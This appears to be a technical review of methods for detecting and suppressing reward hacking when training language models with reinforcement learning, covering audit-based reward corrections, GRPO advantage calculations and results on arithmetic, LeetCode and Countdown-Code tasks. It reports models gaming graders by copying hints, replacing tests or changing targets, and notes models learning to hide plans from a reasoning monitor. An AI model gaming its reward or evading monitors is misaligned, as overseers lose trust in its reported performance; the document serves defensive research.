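Even a few independent labels can be much better than the training reward for choosing a checkpoint. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Rui Wang (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on short arithmetic problems. Each prompt included an answer suggested by a "classmate", which was right 30% of the time. The proxy reward was half a learned estimate of correctness and half a bonus for matching the suggestion.

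Wang saved nine checkpoints from each of 39 runs with various rewards. On average, the checkpoint with the highest proxy score was 12.9 percentage points less accurate than the best of the nine. Combining the proxy with 64 exact labels, or about seven per checkpoint, cut this gap to 2.8 points, and 512 labels cut it to 1.1. The gaps would probably be somewhat larger in practice, because Wang drew the labels from the same saved responses that determined which checkpoint was best.

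However, a developer can only choose among the checkpoints a run produces. When Wang trained on the proxy alone, the best checkpoint in two of three runs was the model before training.

### Adding a few labels to the reward

By the end of those proxy-only runs, the proxy reward had reached 0.959, but accuracy was 31.8%. The model was copying the suggestion 99.7% of the time. In other runs, Wang used an exact grader to check a random 5% or 20% of the training responses, and tried several ways of using its grades.

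The obvious way is to replace the proxy reward with the true grade whenever the exact grader checks a response. At a 5% rate, though, the proxy still supplies 95% of the average reward. A better formula gives each check extra weight to make up for the responses that nobody checked:

$$R = \tilde Y + \frac{V}{\rho}\,(Y - \tilde Y)$$

Here $\tilde Y$ is the proxy reward, $Y$ is the true grade, ρ is the probability of a check, and $V$ is 1 for a checked response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a response copies a wrong suggestion, so its true grade is 0, but it gets a proxy reward of 0.9. If 5% of responses are checked, it keeps the 0.9 when unchecked and gets 0.9 − 0.9/0.05 = −17.1 when checked. The average is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 17.1 = 0, which matches the true grade. Simply replacing the proxy reward with the true grade on checked responses would give an average of 0.855.

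| Reward | Final accuracy (%) | Labels used during training |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 31.8 | 0 |
| Proxy, with ten times the penalty for drift | 79.8 | 0 |
| Simple replacement, 5% checked | 32.0 | 1,242 |
| Simple replacement, 20% checked | 44.8 | 5,145 |
| Weighted correction of the proxy, 5% checked | 96.5 | 1,263 |
| Weighted labels with no proxy, 5% checked | 97.5 | 1,288 |
| True grade for every response | 98.2 | 25,600 |

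The label counts leave out the 4,096 labels that Wang used to build the proxy. The run with weighted labels and no proxy didn't need these labels and ended just as well, so the proxy mainly made learning faster. Accuracy averaged over the whole run was 93.8% with the corrected proxy and 90.1% without any proxy.

The extra weight also makes the reward very noisy. In the example above, its standard deviation is about 3.9, even though the grade itself is either 0 or 1. Training still worked on easy arithmetic with an exact grader, but that is weak evidence that it would work on harder tasks.

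### Opposing the push toward accepted errors

Moya and colleagues, who proved that the training log alone can't guarantee a safe correction, designed one that uses audits. It leaves the reward as it is and adds a second push to each update. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training reward and $h$ the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, which audits make it possible to estimate. The weights then move along

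$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Simply subtracting $h$ would make accepted errors rarer, but it could also make correct responses rarer if the two have features in common. The part in parentheses is therefore $h$ with its component along $g$ removed. Moya and colleagues call this projected audit correction.

The projection keeps the correction from changing how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment. So if the grader rejects no correct responses, any probability the correction removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. Accepted errors become rarer only if the correction lowers their probability faster than training on the reward raises it.

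Moya and colleagues tested the method on a digit-replacement task with another half-billion-parameter Qwen model. A rule might replace 1 with 12 and 2 with 21, so that 121122 becomes 122112122121. The training grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint with the last two digits correct but a mistake earlier in the sequence, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

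At the start of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 69.5% of responses to test problems, and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, it accepted 99.4%, and 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them. The runs that audited a quarter used an average of 72 audits, out of 320 responses.

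The projection may not be necessary. Subtracting $h$ without it gave 96.1% with quarter audits and 98.4% with full audits, although the projected version learned faster at first. The task also favored both corrections. The audits were always right, the test problems used rules that had appeared in training, and each correction moved the weights at least as far as the ordinary update did.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tried an adapted version of the projection in Countdown-Code, where a model can change the puzzle's target. They had adapted it because the original rule ruined the model within one step. The adapted version failed too, with cheating rising from about 25% of responses at the start to 64.8% in the last ten steps. Without the projection, the figure was 15.2%, though each method was run only once. They point out that the ordinary reward still reinforces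 cheating at every step under this method, so they changed the reward instead.

### Where an audit does the most good

Li and colleagues ask which accepted responses to audit and what reward to give those the audit finds to be cheating. Both answers depend on how GRPO compares responses within a group.

In Countdown-Code, the training grader gives 1.2 to a response it accepts and 0.2 to a properly formatted one it rejects. If it accepts two cheats in a group of eight responses and rejects the other six, which are honest failures, the mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.46 (Li and colleagues divide by seven rather than eight when computing the variance). The table shows the advantages and how they change if an audit catches both cheats.

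| Reward for each cheat | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (no audit) | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 0.2 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 (reversed) | −1.62 | +0.54 |

Treating a caught cheat as an ordinary failure makes all eight rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Training pushes the model away from cheating only if a caught cheat gets a lower reward than a failure. If $a$ is the reward for acceptance and $b$ the reward for rejection, Li and colleagues give a caught cheat $2b - a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. Here that is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, and every advantage changes sign.

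If one of the two accepted responses is correct and the other is a cheat, the audit also raises the correct response's advantage. Before the audit, both had an advantage of +1.62. After it, the rewards are 1.2 for the correct response, −0.8 for the cheat and 0.2 for each of the six failures, which gives advantages of +1.87, −1.87 and 0.

An uncaught cheat gains the most when few other responses in its group pass. With $k$ accepted responses in a group of $K$, and all the others getting the same lower reward, each accepted response has an advantage of

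$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of eight, an accepted response has an advantage of 1.62 if two responses are accepted and 0.54 if six are. Reversing a cheat's advantage therefore changes it by 3.24 or 1.08, so catching a cheat has three times the effect in the group with fewer accepted responses. For this reason, Li and colleagues audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted responses, until they reach a limit set as a fraction of all accepted responses.

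Li and colleagues prove that this order is the best among a class of simple rules, provided an audit is no more useful in groups with more passes. That condition could fail if cheats were concentrated in groups where nearly everything passes. It looked reasonable in the first five steps of the LeetCode runs. Between 55% and 63% of the audits made in this order caught a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of those made in random order.

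### Results in LeetCode and Countdown-Code

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode, where a response can supply its own tests, and Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code. In each environment, training started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of responses were cheats and ran for another 40 steps. The partial audits covered about a third of accepted responses on LeetCode and 28% on Countdown-Code. The table gives the percentage of responses that were cheats in the last ten steps of runs where every cheat caught by an audit received the reversed reward.

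| Responses audited | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | Not reported |
| Random single responses | 45.6–55.8 | Not reported |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.3–51.7 | 50.1 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.0–0.2 | 0.1 |
| Every accepted response | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The LeetCode results come from three runs of each kind, except for the single run without audits. The Countdown-Code results come from one run of each kind. On LeetCode, auditing the groups with the fewest passes also used about half as many labels as auditing in random order, because the number of accepted responses fell as the cheating disappeared.

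In Countdown-Code, this method used 28% of the labels a full audit needed (1,403 compared with 5,089 in one pair of runs). Its held-out accuracy was within about two points of the full audit's in all three pairs. It was also 5.3 points higher than that of the run with random group audits.

On LeetCode, removing the cheating produced no detectable gain in held-out accuracy. In the runs with random group audits, the models replaced the tests in 84% to 95% of responses late in training, but they still solved about as many problems as the models that had stopped cheating. Removing the cheating closed the grader gap by lowering the reward to match the accuracy, which is useful for reading the curves.

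The reward for a caught cheat mattered even when Li and colleagues audited everything. Giving it the ordinary failure reward is the same as training on the stricter grader, and in three LeetCode runs this left cheating at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%. One likely reason is that a response that replaces the tests but also solves the problem still gets full reward, so training continues to reinforce replacing the tests. With the reversed reward, a model that replaces the tests and fails gets a lower reward than one that fails without replacing them. A developer who fixes a grader in the middle of a run may therefore still see cheating afterward.

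The audit budget can also be too small. At 10% of accepted responses, cheating on LeetCode stayed above 40% in both runs, while at 20% it fell below 0.3%. Li and colleagues could usually predict this before training by adding up the advantages that cheats would receive under a given audit plan on about 1,000 problems. A negative total predicted that the plan would suppress cheating, and the prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs.

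These audits required 1,403 labels, about 14% of all the responses in the run, whereas the monitoring schedule in the previous section regrades about 2%. Li and colleagues also tested only models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, for 40 steps, so the cheating might return in a longer run.

### Estimating a full audit from a partial one

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in a blog post called *Audit the group, not the patch*, approached the budget differently. As Li and colleagues describe it, they estimate the training signal that a full test suite would give by running that suite on only some groups. If $q$ is the probability of auditing a group, an audited response gets

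$$A_{\text{training}} + \frac{1}{q}\,\big(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{training}}\big)$$

where the two terms are its advantages under the training grader and after a full audit. A response in an unaudited group keeps its original advantage. In the example with two cheats, an audit rate of 28% and the reversed reward, each cheat gets +1.62 without an audit and 1.62 − 3.24/0.28 = −9.95 with one. The average is −1.62, the same as under a full audit.

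Sakib and colleagues measured how noisy such estimates are on saved runs of coding agents, without training a model. They favor auditing groups with more passes because that makes the estimate less noisy. Li and colleagues favor auditing groups with fewer passes because they want to weaken the strongest rewards for cheating.

When Li and colleagues used this correction in training and gave every group the same chance of an audit, cheating in Countdown-Code fell to between 0.4% and 2.2%. But the models' held-out accuracy was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than that of models trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes. A full audit gives the same average update without this loss, so the loss seems to come from noise and from how the audits were spread across groups. In one run, more frequent audits of groups with few passes recovered most of the loss, although choosing the audit rates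 took 5,250 extra labels.

Applying a large correction to a single reward can also fail because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In Countdown-Code, a caught cheat needs a reward of −5.94 to match a full audit on average at a 28% audit rate. If a group has four cheats and four failures, and an audit catches one cheat, the caught cheat gets an advantage of −2.42, each uncaught cheat +0.59 and each failure +0.17. The large penalty increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the other differences, and the uncaught cheats still have the highest advantage. Cheating in that run stayed at about 19%. Without the division, it fell below 1%, though held-out accuracy was again well below that of the simpler method. The training algorithm in the arithmetic experiment doesn't divide by the standard deviation either, which may be one reason its large corrections worked.

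### What happens to the second curve

Once the independent grades affect the reward, the model can learn to satisfy that grader too, even where it grades incorrectly, just as models learned to hide their plans from OpenAI's reasoning monitor. A small gap between the two scores may then mean only that the model has learned to satisfy both graders.

Choosing a checkpoint carries much less of this risk. A choice among 20 checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information about the grader, whereas 1,403 yes-or-no verdicts could convey up to 1,403 bits. The choice also doesn't affect training unless the developer resumes from that checkpoint.

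In the LeetCode runs, the real tests determined which responses to penalize and also supplied the reported cheating rates, so a wrong program that passed them would count as correct for both purposes. The arithmetic and digit tasks avoid this problem because a program can compute the right answer exactly.

Audits chosen for correction are also a poor sample for estimating the accepted-error share. Audits aimed at groups with few passes caught more cheats than randomly ordered audits, so they would overstate the share among all accepted responses. They could later understate it, because cheats can shift into groups with many passes. In LeetCode runs where caught cheats got only the failure reward, the share of cheats that came from groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. To keep plotting a second curve, a developer needs a separate random sample of responses.

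That sample also needs a grader that was not used in the reward and makes different mistakes, such as a person or a different kind of test. If the developer keeps adjusting the run until it does well on this third check, the check gradually loses its independence too.

Simple counts can supplement the independent grades. In the authorization-policy experiments, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the number of features cited in an explanation rose beyond its starting range only with the sufficiency and recall-only graders, the two that rewarded padding. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues' main measures did not capture that responses tended to get longer under some corrections. This left up to 23% of held-out answers unusable, nearly all because they hit the length limit.

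### When the stronger grader is wrong

Random mistakes by the stronger grader may do little harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes training a model of about one billion parameters on grade-school math for 80 steps. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random did no measurable harm. In two runs that rewarded only the format of the answer, the model produced the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose only 30% and 16% as much as it did with exact grading.

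A consistent blind spot is more dangerous, because correcting the cheats that the stronger grader detects can reinforce the ones it misses. Suppose both accepted responses in the group of eight are cheats, and the audit catches only one. The other then takes the place of the correct response in the earlier example, and its advantage rises from +1.62 to +1.87. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a grader with blind spots would push the model toward them, but they didn't test such a grader.

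Wrongly rejecting a correct response also harms training. If a group of eight contains one correct response and seven failures, the correct one should get an advantage of +2.47. If the audit wrongly marks it as a cheat, the response gets −2.47 instead, and the model learns to avoid the only right answer in the group. This method audits groups with few passes first, and those groups often come from hard problems, where a lone success is especially valuable.

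Such mistakes could be common. In the main MBPP runs, a penalty for failing only the extra tests would have fallen on correct programs more often than wrong ones. A milder penalty wouldn't help when the penalized program is the only success in its group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so any reward below that of a failure gives the program nearly the same advantage. It would be safer to confirm a rejection before penalizing the program, for instance by running the failed test on a reference solution.
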